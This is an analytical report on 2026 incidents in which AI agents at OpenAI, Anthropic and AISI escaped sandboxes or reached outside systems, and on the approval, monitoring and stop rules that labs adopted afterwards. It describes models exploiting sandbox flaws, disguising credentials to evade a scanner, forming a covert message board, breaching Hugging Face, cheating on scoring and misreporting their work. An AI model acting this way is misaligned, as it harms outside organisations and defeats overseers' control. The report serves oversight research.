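At OpenAI, a model gained access that both its instructions and its sandbox were supposed to prevent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods and made available for limited, monitored internal use. Earlier models would stop and report back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

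During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and used it to publish the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the leak, which may have done no harm. Several other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later record-setting entries cite it.

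In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not, so asking a person to approve one action at a time may not help.

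OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these incidents. It built new tests from them, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole and can halt it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company restored limited access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion since.

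All of this is OpenAI's own assessment, which gives no figures. OpenAI also judged that every action the safeguards missed was of low severity, which is debatable. In one of its examples, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines, and failed. In another, the model issued a command to stop every process it could on a machine, and harm was avoided because the command timed out, not because of the safeguards.

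OpenAI doesn't say who approved the model's internal use, whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed it, or whether the person who set up the NanoGPT evaluation needed anyone's consent. Nobody granted the model access to GitHub. Access became possible through the decision to run a more persistent model in a sandbox that had contained earlier models partly because they gave up. OpenAI could have had a second person try to break the sandbox before the new model used it. It could also have blocked all outside publication at the network's edge and let only someone outside the team lift the block. The order to use Slack limited what the model was authorised to do but didn't prevent it from doing other things.

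The new monitor sends its alerts to the user, who can let the session continue if the alarm is false. Because the user also wants the task finished, they may dismiss a serious alert in a hurry. Sending serious alerts to the security team as well would reduce this risk.

### Approval requests that nobody reads

All three companies could make their agents ask a person before every risky step, but people who answer dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

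Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of how often people refuse an agent's dangerous requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

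Anthropic has a stake in this result, because it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic's data on real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is less reliable, because people chose which method to use and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

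Independent research suggests that careful developers also approve some agent actions without looking closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The survey also relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits.

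Agents' requests for approval are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. For example, a request might show only a script's name, and approving it would allow whatever the script contained.

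Adding a second approver to every request would do little about this unless the second person read the requests. If two people each had the testers' 13.6% chance of refusing the dangerous command, and judged it independently, at least one would refuse it 25% of the time (1 − 0.864^2). With the 5% chance that testers had after many requests, the figure would be about 10%.

### Asking less often

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are presumably about how to do the work, not whether it is safe, but users are at least reading the plans. A reviewer might well have objected to a plan that began with deleting the Cost Explorer environment.

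An automated check can handle the small requests, but it also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent did more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

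Fixed rules are another alternative. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS announced a service called Greenlight in December 2026. It lets a company write limits for its agents and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them, so they don't have to keep waiting for people. But even a perfect proof can't show that the limits are the right ones. If a rule had given Kiro the engineer's overly broad permissions, Kiro could have obeyed it and still deleted the environment.

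People may also be bad at writing such rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by another researcher in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Manual approval was also unreliable, since people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. Based on their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may just be tired of being asked.

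How much permission rules restrict an agent depends largely on who writes them. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If the company's security staff set the limits instead, a second person is involved before the agent starts, without interrupting the work. Anthropic lets organisations add their own list of actions that its automated check must never approve, even if a user asks for them. An engineer can still leave the mode that uses this check or run the command by hand, so the company also has to limit what the engineer's own account can do.

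That leaves a few actions for which asking a second person for approval in real time is worth the delay. Deleting a production system, publishing outside the company and opening sensitive data to more staff would be sensible ones to start with. An engineer might do any of these only a few times a month, so a colleague could read each request properly.

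## May to August 2026: the human decisions behind test agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the company's network controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff made a series of small decisions about how to set up the tests, how to respond to alerts and when to restart, and the people who made each decision seem not to have known what their colleagues had already found. No published account shows that one person secretly gave the agents internet access.

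Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. OpenAI had reason to word it carefully, since Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week. OpenAI kept the report mainly technical, named nobody who had approved anything, and said it was still reviewing how staff had responded.

### How OpenAI set up the tests

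OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, the system prompts that tell its released agents to stay within bounds, or the second model that reviews those agents' riskier actions.

The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal store of software packages, which could go online to fetch new ones. Many separate workloads logged in to this store with the same credential, by design. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore leave each other notes there without breaking into anything, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. Whoever chose the shared credential probably wanted to make packages easy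 to install, and may not have realized that it also gave the agents a way to communicate.

Network settings varied by workload, and some workloads had limited web access. OpenAI doesn't say who chose the settings or whether anyone else had to agree to them. It says the settings balanced security and usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

Someone also decided how long the agents could keep trying. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, yet OpenAI let some agents spend far more effort on a task than its products allow. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators need tasks that current models can't do in order to tell when a new model is better. But they would have lost less information by lowering the limit on effort than by leaving those tasks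 out, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

### What staff knew, and when

The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to | An internal team |
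| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it was not required | On-call response staff |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of the package store, and took it offline | Incident responders and the leaders responsible for them |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed with a rebuilt store | Not stated |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
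| July 19–20 | Staff traced a new alert to ExploitGym, stopped the runs and connected them to Hugging Face | Security staff, then executives |

OpenAI doesn't say what the team did after its discovery in May. An agent that gets online during a training run can look like an ordinary bug, and the team may have reported it as one. The delay mattered because OpenAI trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions.

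The alert on June 27 concerned agents scanning the research network. On-call staff may have been reassured when they learned that the scanning came from ExploitGym, which exists to make agents attack things. They knew about the message board, but they evidently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the package store on June 26. Responders discovered that only on July 5.

OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that a stop was unnecessary, which leaves it unclear whom they advised and who made the decision. Pausing the run that Saturday would have delayed it by perhaps a day or two and left the decision to more senior staff.

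On July 5 and 6, responders to the compromise revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Within about a day of the restart, agents were online again by another route, and they soon built a new message board. OpenAI says that the earlier board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time of the July 5 incident. But on-call staff had identified it eight days before, and another team had seen it in May.

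That admission covers only one group of leaders. OpenAI doesn't say what the heads of research knew, or whether anyone told the Safety Advisory Group about the warnings in May and June. It also doesn't say whether the leaders who handled the compromise approved the restart.

OpenAI's earlier account, which staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, left a somewhat different impression. Fortune (2026) reported from the talk that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reported that the company had cleared the message board and believed the problem was fixed. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the clearing of the board a "side effect" of rebuilding the package store.

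Both accounts could be true if technicians had noticed the messages and their leaders had not. If staff removed the board on purpose and then restarted the tests, they misjudged a risk they knew about, but if they wiped it without knowing what it was, nobody had given them the information they needed.

OpenAI was also slow to stop the tests on July 19. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. Responders may have needed that time to find the source, or been unsure whether they could halt the evaluation. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause activity and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July.

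By then, Hugging Face had been dealing with the break-in for days and had disclosed it publicly on July 16. OpenAI says it got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the two companies did not communicate until around July 20, when Hugging Face had already called in the FBI. Both accounts could be true if the first contact was a routine customer enquiry. Of the about 1,200 agents on the message board, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

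The Stack criticised OpenAI for taking no decisive action after a team saw forbidden internet access more than a month before the attack. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On the published evidence, the failure was that local teams' decisions never reached anyone with a wider view. The team in May knew about the internet access, the on-call staff in June knew about the message board and the scanning, and the responders in July knew that agents had taken over the package store. As in Stasser and Titus's experiments, the facts supported a different decision once combined. If OpenAI had required responders to read every earlier report about ExploitGym and the package store before restarting the tests, they would probably have seen that this was the third warning in six weeks.

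### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so the report is good evidence of what the agents did.

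The investigation is much weaker evidence of what people did. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sighting in May and the slow stop on July 19. Nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. The advice of June 27 and the restart fell within the period, but the seven agreed questions covered only the models, their instructions and their behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

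OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings.

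The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review it. METR warns that this model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt its researchers gave the agents. According to METR, which describes the prompt but doesn't quote it in full, the researchers told each agent to use only a specified flaw in the target software and claimed that the agent would fail if it used any other method. The prompt therefore did not invite the agents to attack other companies. Forlini also noted that the technical report contained no examples of the agents'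 real messages, but OpenAI included several in its blog post the same day.

The more important omissions in OpenAI's timeline concern what staff knew and did. According to The Decoder, Reuters reported that before the incident an agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to bypass internal restrictions. The timeline doesn't show who found such notes or what they did next. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Many people may have known this at the time, or the researchers may have learned it from the later investigation.

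METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR could not query the main model, and its remit did not cover how training had shaped the model's behaviour. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked for and what their agents did, according to The Next Web. Such records would show the instructions behind a test, but investigators would need on-call logs and staff messages to find out why someone advised against stopping it. A subpoena is more likely than such a law to produce those.

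### Anthropic and a connection that nobody had checked

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that its Claude models had got online. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that in six of those runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

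The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. Irregular, the testing firm also involved in Meta's incident, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew of the connection.

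Anthropic wrote the prompt and chose to run the models without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, while Irregular built the environment. By Anthropic's account, nobody decided to allow internet access, so nobody approved it. Anthropic doesn't explain the misunderstanding further, but when two companies divide the work this way, each can easily assume the other has checked the connection.

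Anthropic says either company could have made the incidents less likely by testing every route to the internet before starting, monitoring the runs live, or reviewing the logs more thoroughly. The first would have taken little effort, since an engineer could have tried to open an ordinary website from one of the test machines. Anthropic also thinks Claude might have stayed within the exercise if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

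Anthropic contrasts its case with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier and Claude used an open path. It therefore regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. This is mostly fair to the models, which had false information about where they were, but it is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company and carried on. The failure was also easier for staff at Anthropic and Irregular to prevent, because they needed only to check whether a connection was open, whereas OpenAI would have had to anticipate flaws that nobody had yet found.

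Anthropic found the incidents by looking for them. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by July 30 had noticed anything, so these cases might never have been discovered without the review.

Irregular, a contractor, worked for several developers. On July 29, it told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had let OpenAI's models exploit a real website, whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. If all of these developers relied on Irregular to check the connection, having more customers added no protection. Each might have assumed that a specialist firm with such experienced customers had secure tests.

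### AISI and internet access by default

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other organisations' models before and after release. From July 25 to 28, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

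The AISI runs are the clearest case of people deliberately giving agents new capabilities, because AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers. AISI says both choices were standard in its cybersecurity tests. It doesn't name an approver, and there may not have been one for these runs, because staff were using the usual settings. Anthropic and OpenAI were also involved, since AISI could disable their classifiers only as a trusted testing partner. OpenAI has promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, but hasn't said whether anyone made such a request for these runs.

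AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It says staff must now justify internet access each time, and that it should have had monitoring designed to track the test as it ran. It is also adding checks that tasks are solvable, because a faulty prompt had led some agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. The prompt listed the networks agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the wider internet.

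AISI began the runs four days after OpenAI disclosed that agents with reduced safeguards had attacked another company. AISI's summary of the incident doesn't discuss this public warning. Its test already allowed internet access, so its agents faced even fewer barriers to reaching outside systems than OpenAI's did. Staff may have thought the lesson was about agents escaping from a sandbox, which wasn't a concern in their test.

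AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He wrote this on August 5, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed similar attacks, which made it easier to say. Still, anyone planning the test in late July could have seen that only an agent's own judgement would stop it from attacking the wrong system.

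After its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, AISI acted much faster than OpenAI had. The team running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. It must have helped that the incident was smaller and that the agents had not taken over AISI's own systems. But staff also evidently did not have to wait for someone to decide whether they could stop the test.

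Some commentators suspected that the developers' incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to Pinsent Masons. That is less plausible because AISI, which sells no models, also had to admit a mistake. Hugging Face had also reported its break-in before OpenAI knew that OpenAI was responsible.

### Whether realistic tests need fewer safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all defend switching off classifiers by saying they need to know what a model can do without them. The argument is sound within limits, since developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they can decide how strong its safeguards should be.

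But this doesn't justify running the tests with so little supervision, because a monitor can alert a person without changing what the model can do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. But even a much less reliable monitor could have helped, because the attack lasted three days.

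The decision to leave out instructions is harder to judge. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and agent software could cut the rate at which a model attacked systems outside the test by more than 99%. It hasn't said how they affected the model's scores. If the scores barely changed, OpenAI had little reason to leave them out. If the scores fell sharply, evaluators could reasonably choose a more informative test over a safer one, as long as the network was secure.

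The best argument for realism is that real attackers can look things up and download tools online, so a model tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. A government might then prepare for the wrong threat. AISI gave this reason for its open connection. But it also says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had alternatives to full access. For example, a test could offer copies of common tools and reference sites and block everything else. This would probably lower some scores, but AISI has not published an estimate of how much.

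A test that agents can escape may also measure their abilities less accurately. Within hours of finding one another, the ExploitGym agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. According to METR, OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. An agent could therefore have earned a high score by cheating, and the staff who chose safeguards based on that score would have misjudged its abilities. Similarly, when a model breaks into a real company by mistake, evaluators learn little about whether it could have solved the exercise.

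The people who choose the settings also don't bear most of the risk. A research team gets better data from an open connection, while Hugging Face, or a volunteer who maintains free software, deals with the attack. Neither agreed to take part, which is another reason to require approval from outside the team before a test model goes online.

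## August to December 2026: authority to stop, and outside checks

On July 19, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests behind the attack on Hugging Face. In August, the company introduced a rule giving them 30 minutes. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back new models and agreed to let outsiders examine some of their work. Nearly all the evidence on how well these measures have worked comes from the two companies.

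### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The procedure starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the model's available reasoning and its use of tools, looking for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI and its technical report on the breach describe what should happen next:

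1. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern.
2. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
3. The people it pages may end the experiment.
4. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If this rule had applied to the 12:03 alert on July 19, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, about five hours before they began to stop them.

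The new rule also requires staff to show that the agents have not crossed the boundary, not just where an alarm came from. On June 27, the on-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. They could not have met the new requirement, because the agents had crossed the boundary. But a separate cybersecurity tool raised that alert, and in August OpenAI was still working out which security signals should trigger which response.

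The technical report says only that OpenAI "expects" staff to pause work when problems are unresolved, and that OpenAI is working on a way to end tests when nobody answers a page. CyberScoop's summary says instead that the pause will be automatic. Several other items that the report lists as "changes made" were also unfinished.

| | In force in August | In development in August | Reported since |
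|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Paging at any hour for the most severe | A list of behaviours that require escalation | OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools |
| Stopping | Staff may end a run, and should pause it after 30 minutes | Automatic stops; a tool to halt every test of one kind | Guidelines of September call for automatic pauses in training |
| Restarting | No named approver | Rules on who approves it | Senior leaders can veto the continuation of a frontier training run |
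| Live internet for research | Blocked for high-risk work, case by case for other work | Tighter limits on all outgoing connections | OpenAI rules it out for frontier training |

The report doesn't say who decides the individual cases in the last row.

The monitoring requirement covers training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It therefore depends on OpenAI judging a model's ability correctly, which OpenAI admits it failed to do with the model that escaped. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so managers will have a reason to define the covered group narrowly.

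DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a *New York Times* investigation, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the breach to say that the newest models were not being properly monitored during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to employees, Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved. A spokesperson said OpenAI took such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster". The 30-minute rule would now let staff in the same position stop a run after a severe alert, but it would not let them delay a test because they thought it was not being monitored closely enough.

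In a new incident in September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training on its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal*'s account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doesn't give the time between the first alert and the stop, so the incident is little help in judging whether staff can meet the 30-minute limit. It is evidence that the new network controls still had holes and that OpenAI was willing to pause much more than a single run.

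### Safety cases before training

An alert can only stop a run that has already started. On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

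The main claim in a training run's safety case might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. That claim could rest on three smaller ones: the sandbox has no route to the internet, monitors would catch an attempt to find one, and staff could stop the run in time. Each needs evidence, such as a record of how often other models tried to break out of the same sandbox and failed. If an engineer later opens a live connection, the first of the three becomes false and the safety case no longer covers the run. Someone who compares the run with the safety case after every change can therefore catch a capability grant that looks too small for a committee.

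*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how safety cases would be reviewed and approved under the proposed guidelines. A staff member who didn't write the safety case must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk independently, and write a "dissent report" with the findings. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

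In the earlier worked example, three people with independent judgement would all approve a harmful act only 0.4% of the time (0.1587^3), compared with 16% for one person. At least one of them would also block a good act 40% of the time (1 − 0.8413^3), though here the team could fix the problem and apply again. The 0.4% figure is too low for OpenAI, because two of these three leaders run research and all three read the same document. The dissent report should help with their reliance on one document, especially if its author has seen the model misbehave and knows something the training team left out.

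Beyond the first approval, the guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that undermines the safety case. They also say training should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should have access to the documents, and auditors should be able to verify the claims. OpenAI also wants to judge each run's leader partly on the run's safety case and on how they respond to incidents, which could offset some of the pressure to finish on time.

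In September, safety cases were still partly an aspiration for OpenAI. The company called them a "north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that developers didn't foresee. It was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice. By November 18, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

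Control Room requires research jobs to link to an approved safety case, but an engineer could link a new job to an old case that assumed less access, perhaps without noticing the difference. The software could prevent some of this by comparing the job's actual network settings and credentials with those listed in the case.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had stopped or reversed some of its training before the summer. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please whatever scored its work. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments (the tasks and scoring rules it uses in reinforcement learning) for about a month. Staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and readmitted those only after they were fixed.

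Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, mainly describes the company's response to the incidents disclosed in July and August. It reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test were running again and most training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review or an improved monitor.

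Anthropic attached conditions to the restart. In its own tests, a new monitor blocks the action when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly has internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with weakened cyber safeguards must agree to keep them offline by default and to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is closed. They must also first let the model try to break out under close supervision, and check that the exercise can be solved. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to assess whether they could detect and stop a model that went out of bounds.

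The check before every evaluation addresses the failure at Irregular, where neither company had tested the connection. It would work best if the tester had to send Anthropic the result each time, because otherwise Anthropic has to take the tester's word for it.

The post also says that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. This began in early April, months before Anthropic discovered the incidents. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, particularly those run by other organisations, where the incidents happened.

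Anthropic's experience also points to a weakness in OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems in training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. People paged at 3 AM for the tenth time in a month may do the same. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI could have someone outside the paged teams check a sample of dismissed alarms.

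Anthropic writes that "we" paused, without naming who decided to pause or who approved the restart. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. The company had also dropped the general form of its commitment to pause in February. The August pauses therefore seem to have been management's choice, and an employee who wanted one would have had little in the policy to cite.

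Anthropic can't rely only on tests before release. It later said that its audits had not revealed that its models could misbehave this severely. It has since added a test in which the exercise is misconfigured and has no legitimate solution, similar to the conditions in some of the incidents.

On November 30, Amodei announced another delay. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic postponed the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it, because the model's safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions weren't ready. Amodei said the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied by January. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports instead that Anthropic delayed the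 model's training by at least six weeks. The passages CyberScoop quotes from Amodei's essay are about release and internal deployment.

The limit on employees matters most here, because a company that delays only the release could still give the model wide access to its own code and systems. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. If someone is assigned to review the model, they could use those two weeks to object before other teams depend on it.

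### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

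The contrast with the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is encouraging. This time, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that worried its researchers, could compare the new model's results with the previous model's, and acted on them before the public had access.

It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but that doesn't show she had the authority to make it or that she recommended it. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the final say on deployment to the chief executive or someone he designates. The *Journal*'s account, as Mowshowitz quotes it, attributes the decision only to "the company", and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the SSC. Outsiders don't know whether anyone senior wanted to launch, so they can't tell whether the safety staff won a dispute or everyone agreed.

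Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable product for safety, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. Still, OpenAI gave up selling this version and had to do more training on the same base model, and Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position. As reported, the decision covered only the release, not use by OpenAI's own staff.

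### Evaluators inside the companies

Because the companies decide what to disclose about all this, it matters whether outsiders can check. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's first outside checker was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and Anthropic pays for it. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no outside checker should do other significant business with the developer it checks.

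Companies pay their financial auditors too, so the fee alone doesn't disqualify Accenture. The letter's objection is to the other business, which a harsh report could put at risk. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting, and said it was discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. CyberScoop reported that METR and SecureBio had joined Accenture inside Anthropic by November 30.

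An evaluator with an employee's access could discover a skipped review within weeks by comparing the permissions models have with the records of who approved them. But someone has to make that comparison part of the job, because an expert who spends four months studying a model's reasoning could easily never open the approval records.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

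- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
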